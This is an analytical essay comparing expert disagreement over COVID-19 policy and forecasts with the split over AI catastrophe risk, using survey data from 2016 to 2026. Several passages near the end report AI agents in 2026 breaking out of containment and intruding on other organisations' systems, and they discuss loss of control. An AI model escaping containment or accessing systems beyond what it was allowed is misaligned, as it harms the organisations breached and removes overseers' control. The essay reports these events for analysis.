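Values were more visible in October 2020, when scientists signed rival public statements. The Great Barrington Declaration called for people at low risk to return to normal life while society protected the most vulnerable. It predicted that immunity would build up as healthy people caught the virus. The John Snow Memorandum, published in *The Lancet*, replied that any strategy relying on immunity from infection was flawed, because uncontrolled spread would cause preventable illness and death.

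Part of the disagreement was factual. The declaration's plan could work only if frail people could be kept apart from everyone else, but many of them depended on carers who could catch the virus elsewhere. The timing of a vaccine also mattered, because restrictions save more lives if they postpone infections until people can be vaccinated, and in October nobody knew how long that would take.

The two sides also disagreed about whose losses should count most. Lockdowns took schooling and work from young people, who were in little danger, while the virus mostly killed the old. Ioannidis had pointed out in March that most victims would not have had long to live, unlike the many young people who died in the 1918 flu pandemic. Suppose one policy leads to the deaths of 1,000 people who each had ten years left, and another to the deaths of 200 people who each had fifty. The first policy causes five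 times as many deaths, but both lose 10,000 years of life. Two experts with identical forecasts could therefore sign different statements because one counted deaths and the other counted years of life lost.

Both groups were vague about the part of the problem that mattered more to their opponents. A letter to Princeton Alumni Weekly criticised the declaration for offering no concrete plan to protect the vulnerable. Science for the People's *The Politics of Scientific Consensus* criticised the memorandum for calling for social and financial programmes to deal with the effects of restrictions without giving any details.

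Experts continued to disagree after the emergency ended. In *In Covid's Wake*, the political scientists Stephen Macedo and Frances Lee used a statistical comparison to argue that lockdowns did not work. A letter in Princeton Alumni Weekly counters that research from around the world found that control measures reduced transmission, and that 300,000 American deaths could have been averted before vaccines were widely available. It adds that most of the choices that saved lives were less strict than lockdown. The two sides may therefore partly be discussing different policies. In *Revisionism in the Wake of Covid*, a conversation published by Weitz, one speaker interprets the book as arguing that saving a million lives did not justify the disruption. That is a value judgment, which someone could accept while believing that every restriction worked.

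### How well the experts forecast

In April 2020, Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter asked 140 British experts and 2,086 members of the public for four predictions about the end of the year (*How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, 2021). For each prediction, participants also gave a range that they thought had a 75% chance of containing the true value. The experts included 65 statisticians, 44 modellers, 35 clinicians and 19 epidemiologists, and some had more than one of these roles.

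| By the end of 2020 | Experts' median | Public's median | Outcome | Experts whose range included it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in the UK | 30,000 | 20,000 | 75,346 | 36% |
| Infections in the UK | 4 million | 250,000 | 6.4 million | 40% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 10 | 50 | 4.6 | 42% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 9.5 | 40 | 11.8 | 57% |

The outcomes in the last three rows are estimates. The worldwide fatality rate, about 0.46%, was inside the range Ioannidis had given for Americans in March, and the British rate was slightly above it.

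If the experts had judged their own uncertainty well, about 75% of them would have been right in each row, and the average expert's ranges would have included three of the four outcomes. The actual average was 1.8, so the experts were overconfident. They still did much better than the public. The average was 0.5 for members of the public and 0.7 for the quarter of them who did best on a numeracy test.

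Recchia and colleagues recruited the experts through social media, and presumably few of them were advising the government. The researchers also asked for a best guess before a range, which tends to make people's ranges too narrow. Since the four questions were closely related, someone who misjudged one was likely to misjudge others.

McAndrew and Reich's study began earlier and focused on specialists. They surveyed 41 American disease modellers in 13 weekly rounds from February to May 2020, with about 19 taking part in each round, and averaged the answers into a combined forecast. In mid-March, when fewer than 100 Americans had died, this forecast gave a 66% chance of more than 100,000 deaths that year and about a 45% chance of more than 250,000. The median predictions, from about 150,000 to just over 250,000, were too low, but the stated range included the true figure all five times the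 modellers answered the question.

The combined forecast did better partly because it was so uncertain. In the first of these five surveys, its range for deaths started at 6,000. Individual modellers were much too confident. Recchia and colleagues note that 18 of them predicted the number of confirmed cases on 29 March, less than two weeks ahead, and for 15 of them the true number was higher than the largest figure they had given. Averaging confident forecasts that disagree produces a wide range, which is an advantage when nobody knows much.

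Experts sometimes overestimated the danger too. *The need for methodological pluralism in epidemiological modelling* reports that in December 2021 the British government's scientific advisers projected that deaths would peak at 600 to 6,000 a day if restrictions stayed as they were. The restrictions did not change, and deaths peaked at 202 a day. Forecasts of the 2014 Ebola outbreak had also tended to be too high. These mistakes are a good reason to widen the range of expert forecasts, but not to correct every forecast upwards or downwards.

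The pandemic also allowed a small comparison between specialists and practised general forecasters, the groups that disagree most about AI. In early May 2020 the modellers' median prediction for American deaths that year was 256,000, while users of the forecasting site Metaculus predicted 197,000. The modellers were closer, but Metaculus users reportedly beat infectious disease specialists on several other questions. *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time* reports similarly mixed results from studies in Germany, Poland and Britain, in which groups of people predicted COVID-19 cases better than computer models did but predicted deaths less well.

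### Where the comparison with AI stops

COVID-19 shows that experts can split badly over a harm that is close in time. This doesn't rule out an effect of distance on how they see AI, since a danger can also feel remote because it seems unlikely. Experts on the pandemic also agreed that the harm was real. They disagreed about how large it would become and what was worth doing about it, whereas some AI researchers doubt that the predicted catastrophe can happen at all.

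Epidemiologists had precedents too. Ioannidis compared the virus with seasonal flu and the 1918 pandemic. Lipsitch argued that epidemics like COVID-19 do not disappear by themselves, citing SARS, a related disease that public health measures stopped in 2003. They could disagree about which comparison was best, but they had records of who had caught each disease and who had died.

Above all, COVID-19 forecasters could soon check their predictions against what happened. In McAndrew and Reich's first four surveys, the modellers' predictions of the coming week's cases were on average 51% too low. In the next nine, after the researchers had started sending them weekly results, the average error was 2.5%. Feedback may not explain all of the improvement, since testing also improved and the researchers changed how they asked the question. In Germany, people surveyed in mid-March 2020 predicted how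 many would die of COVID-19 by the end of the year, and the death toll passed their median answer 16 days later. People who forecast an AI catastrophe by 2100 can't check their predictions against weekly results.

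## Has the split narrowed as advanced AI came closer?

Since 2020 many experts have come to expect advanced AI much sooner, and in 2026 AI agents broke into other organisations' computers. These developments allow a rough test of the four explanations, because each implies something about how the gap between experts should have responded.

| Explanation | If advanced AI seems closer | If AI does something people feared |
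|---|---|---|
| Framing | The gap shrinks because the danger feels less remote | The gap shrinks if the event makes the danger feel closer |
| Evidence standards | Little change, because a date is only a forecast | The gap shrinks |
| Values | Little change | Little change |
| Community | Little change | Little change, because each group interprets the event in its own way |

Explanations based on values and on community predict much the same thing, so the test can't distinguish between them. Discounting is a small exception, because a person who discounts should care somewhat more about a catastrophe as its date approaches. At a discount rate of 2% a year, a catastrophe 38 years away has 47% of its full weight, and one 24 years away has 62%.

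### AI researchers' answers since 2016

The longest series of surveys comes from AI Impacts, a research group that surveys people who have published in leading AI conferences and journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, compares the 2016, 2022 and 2023 rounds. AI Impacts asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. It also asked participants to assume that such machines exist and to divide 100% probability among five outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad (for example, human extinction).

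| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even chance that machines can do every task | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Median chance of an extremely good outcome | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Median chance of an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| People who gave an extremely bad outcome at least 10% | – | 48% | 38% |
| People who wanted more priority for AI safety research | 49% | 68% | 70% |

Between 2022 and 2023, the expected wait for advanced AI fell from about 38 years to 24. The median estimated chance of an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5% and the average fell from 14% to 9%, though people's fears should have risen if remoteness had been keeping them down. Support for safety research grew, but almost entirely between 2016 and 2022, when the forecast date hardly moved.

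This counts against framing, though not conclusively. The wait shrank by seven years between the first two surveys, but six of those years had passed by the second survey, so the forecast date barely changed. Opinions may also take more than a year to adjust to a new forecast.

When an average falls and the median doesn't, it is often because fewer people gave very high figures. Opinion may therefore have narrowed slightly because fewer respondents were very worried, whereas if framing explained the split, we would expect the doubters to move. This is uncertain because the surveys did not have the same participants. AI Impacts invited authors from two conferences in 2022 and from six venues in 2023, although the newcomers gave similar answers. The margin of error around the 2023 dates is also narrower than before, but Grace and colleagues attribute this to the larger sample, not to agreement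 among the participants.

The dates depend heavily on wording. In 2023, the half of participants who named a year for a given probability put the even chance 17 years away, while the half who gave a probability for a given year put it 34 years away. When the question was about automating every occupation instead of every task, the date was 2116. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, adds that analysts have to choose how to turn each person's few answers into a curve and how to combine the curves. A 13-year change in the answers to an identical question is therefore more informative than the date 2047.

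Only 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part, and worried researchers may have been more likely to answer. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that participants who had thought little or not at all about smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5% median for extinction or a similar disaster. This is also mild evidence against the community explanation, since these people can't have absorbed much from AI safety circles. But someone who has never considered the question might choose 5% just because it is a convenient number. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024 and still described its results as "coming soon" in October 2025.

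The series also tracks only one side of the dispute over time. The questions about a wider range of risks were new in 2023, when 86% of participants thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern and 71% thought the same of worsening inequality. Without earlier answers, we can't tell whether researchers had changed how they ranked these harms against extinction.

### The same people, nine months apart

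The Forecasting Research Institute now questions a fixed panel every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes its experts as computer scientists, economists and technologists, and the institute also surveys superforecasters and members of the public. In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the panel again answered a question from the previous summer about how much AI will have changed society by 2040. The question uses a scale that places credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9, and the rise of humans at 10, the highest level.

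| | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average expected impact, summer 2025 | 7.86 | 7.50 | 7.18 |
| Average expected impact, spring 2026 | 8.06 | 7.89 | 7.25 |
| Median year AI can do eight-hour software tasks with 80% success | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Median year most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050 | 2047 | – |

The gap between experts and superforecasters fell from 0.36 to 0.17 points, mostly because the superforecasters changed their views. In the 2022 tournament, they expected AI to win a mathematics gold medal five years later than the experts did, but by 2026 they expected AGI three years earlier than the experts did. Most of the sceptics in 2023 were superforecasters, but superforecasters are no longer clearly the more cautious group when forecasting AI's capabilities.

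New evidence is one plausible reason. When the survey opened on 20 April, the best AI model could complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert an hour and a half. The median superforecaster expected that task length to reach 3.5 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, announced a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model. Still, most individuals changed their forecasts of AI's impact only a little. About 15% raised theirs by more than a point, and 11% lowered theirs by more than a point.

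The expert panel's date of 2050 and the AI Impacts survey's 2047 came from different people answering different questions, so the later date does not show that experts have pushed back their forecasts. The panel's definition of AGI leaves out physical work, which should make its date earlier. But its members were estimating when most of their fellow panellists would agree that AGI had arrived, assuming that this happens before 2100.

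Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked the 2022 forecasts on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. Superforecasters and subject experts had done about equally well, so neither group's record was a reason to trust it over the other.

### Forecasts of harm and the break-ins of 2026

Experts who agree about how powerful AI will be still do not clearly agree about the risk of disaster. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the panel's forecasts from May and June. The median expert put the chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly up to 2030, and 10% if it progresses rapidly. AI experts in the 2022 tournament had given a 12% chance of a catastrophe of about the same size, without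 assuming any particular speed of progress.

The experts of 2026 seem, if anything, less worried than those of 2022. Recruitment may explain this, since many experts in the tournament had links to effective altruism. The institute's summary gives no figure for superforecasters on this question, but they were slightly more worried than the experts about smaller disasters. They gave a 70% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, compared with the experts' 62%.

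Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would ever kill a tenth of humanity, because some expected smaller accidents to lead to protective rules first.

The survey closed on 10 June, so these answers can't show whether the break-ins that followed changed anyone's mind. In July, an OpenAI model broke out of containment and breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026). Hendrix (2026) reports in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* that agents operated by Anthropic and Meta had also intruded on outside systems by October.

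The break-ins also don't show that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off, a finding that the sceptics of 2023 said would worry them more. Someone would have to ask the same people again to learn whether the incidents changed their views at all.

One earlier event suggests how they might answer. After Anthropic held Mythos back from general release, the institute asked its panel when a major government would restrict an AI model. Forecasters who expected a restriction soon took Anthropic's decision as a sign that dangerous capabilities had arrived. Those who expected a longer wait argued that governments don't need to act if companies restrain themselves. METR (2025) had noticed the same difficulty with tests of whether AI can do AI research, where people disagreed about what the results implied even as the measurements improved.

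The people who were already worried have become more urgent. In September 2026 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano said he now saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). Jacob Coxon had just resigned from Anthropic, writing in a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) collects other estimates of the risk of extinction. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put it at about 50% without giving a date, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

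Reporters look for alarming estimates, so these figures are weak evidence about experts in general. They do show that expected dates have not shortened equally for everyone, which is a problem for the test. Coxon's colleagues were thinking about 2030, while the median expert on the institute's panel was thinking about 2050 for AGI. For someone with the later date in mind, the danger may still feel too distant for framing to have had much effect.

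A wider group of researchers may also have shifted. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) described a survey, reported in November, in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, only 35% preferred slower progress. But that survey asked a milder question: what speed would make people most optimistic about humanity's future. Researchers can also want a slowdown because of jobs or disinformation without fearing extinction.

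### An argument about speed

The arguments have changed more visibly than the forecasts. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI a transformative technology and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, and want evidence about how far that could go. But they don't assume that such automation leads to superintelligence, and they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended tasks.

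Kapoor and colleagues mainly argue that people and organisations will change more slowly than the technology, and that this will set the pace of AI's effects. Their chart has one axis for how seriously someone takes AI's potential and another for how seriously they take the obstacles to its use. They say many heads of AI companies take only the potential seriously, and so predict a century of progress within a few years. Kapoor and colleagues take both seriously. They see making AI pursue the right goals as one defence among several, and think society has most neglected resilience, its ability to withstand and recover from harm.

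This is less of a conversion than it might seem. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor had already compared AI to electricity and the internet and rejected the picture of a "potentially superintelligent entity". The blogger oliviahelens, who considers the danger urgent, replied in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that many readers like the essay because they want it to be true. That may explain the essay's popularity, but it isn't a reason to think the essay is wrong.

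Christiano's warning, which came two months before the 2026 article, conflicts with it over whether slow institutions offer any protection. A hospital may need years to reorganise its work around AI, but the agents that broke into other companies did not have to wait for those companies to adopt anything. If AI could escape human control in the same way, slow institutions would mainly delay the response, which is what worried the forecasters on the panel.

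AI would need power over the physical world to overpower humanity, and the sceptics of 2023 expected it to gain that power slowly. It would therefore help both sides to identify which steps towards a catastrophe depend on people changing how they work.

Many AI ethics researchers reject the terms of the argument. Emily Bender, a critic of the 2023 pause letter, maintains that "artificial intelligence" does not refer to any coherent set of technologies, existing or soon to exist. Her *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) traces how people have used the idea to allocate resources. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, criticize protesters on similar grounds, arguing that opposing "AI" as if it were a single agent unintentionally reinforces companies' hype and power.

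People who hold this view don't think AGI is a definite thing that could arrive, so for them a forecast of 2030 instead of 2050 doesn't bring anything closer. They might also hear a warning from inside an AI company as more hype. Coxon anticipated this by insisting that the fear was "not a marketing stunt". Bender and her co-authors had also complained of hype in 2023, and this continuity is what we would expect if values and community explain the split. It is also consistent with a high standard of evidence, since a break-in by one program does not establish that "AI" in general is escaping control.

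There are some signs of common ground. In July 2026 employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, which asks the US government to support international work on ways to control the pace of automated AI research. Its 1,386 signatories include Laura Weidinger, known for research on the ethical and social risks of language models, whose comment warns against a race without assurances on governance, safety and the public interest.

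### Too many changes at once

Even a clear change in the split would be hard to attribute to one cause. The expected date of human-level AI moved much earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, but over the same period OpenAI released ChatGPT, thousands of people signed the two public warnings, and governments began to discuss regulation. A researcher who became more worried that year could have been responding to any of these.

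In 2026, politics made it even harder to tell why experts' views might be changing. While the break-ins provided new evidence, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models and President Trump rejected calls for a slowdown. In five national polls that Hendrix compares, between 55% and 77% of American adults thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down. Democrats tended to be more worried than Republicans, although Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* argues that the political left has mostly refused to engage seriously with the technology. If experts take cues from their political side, the split could narrow or widen even if nobody learned anything new about the danger.

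Money makes the public statements harder to interpret. Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, doubts that companies will slow down, because their incentives discourage it. An executive who calls for restraint may be frightened, or may want rivals to be restrained too. A company's staff will also seem calmer if the most worried employees resign, as Coxon did, even though nobody has changed their mind.

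The Forecasting Research Institute could separate some of these causes by asking the same panel its May and June questions again. If estimates of catastrophe rose while the expected dates did not change, that would favour evidence standards over framing as an explanation. To learn about the split itself, the institute would also have to report the answers of AI ethics and AI safety researchers separately.
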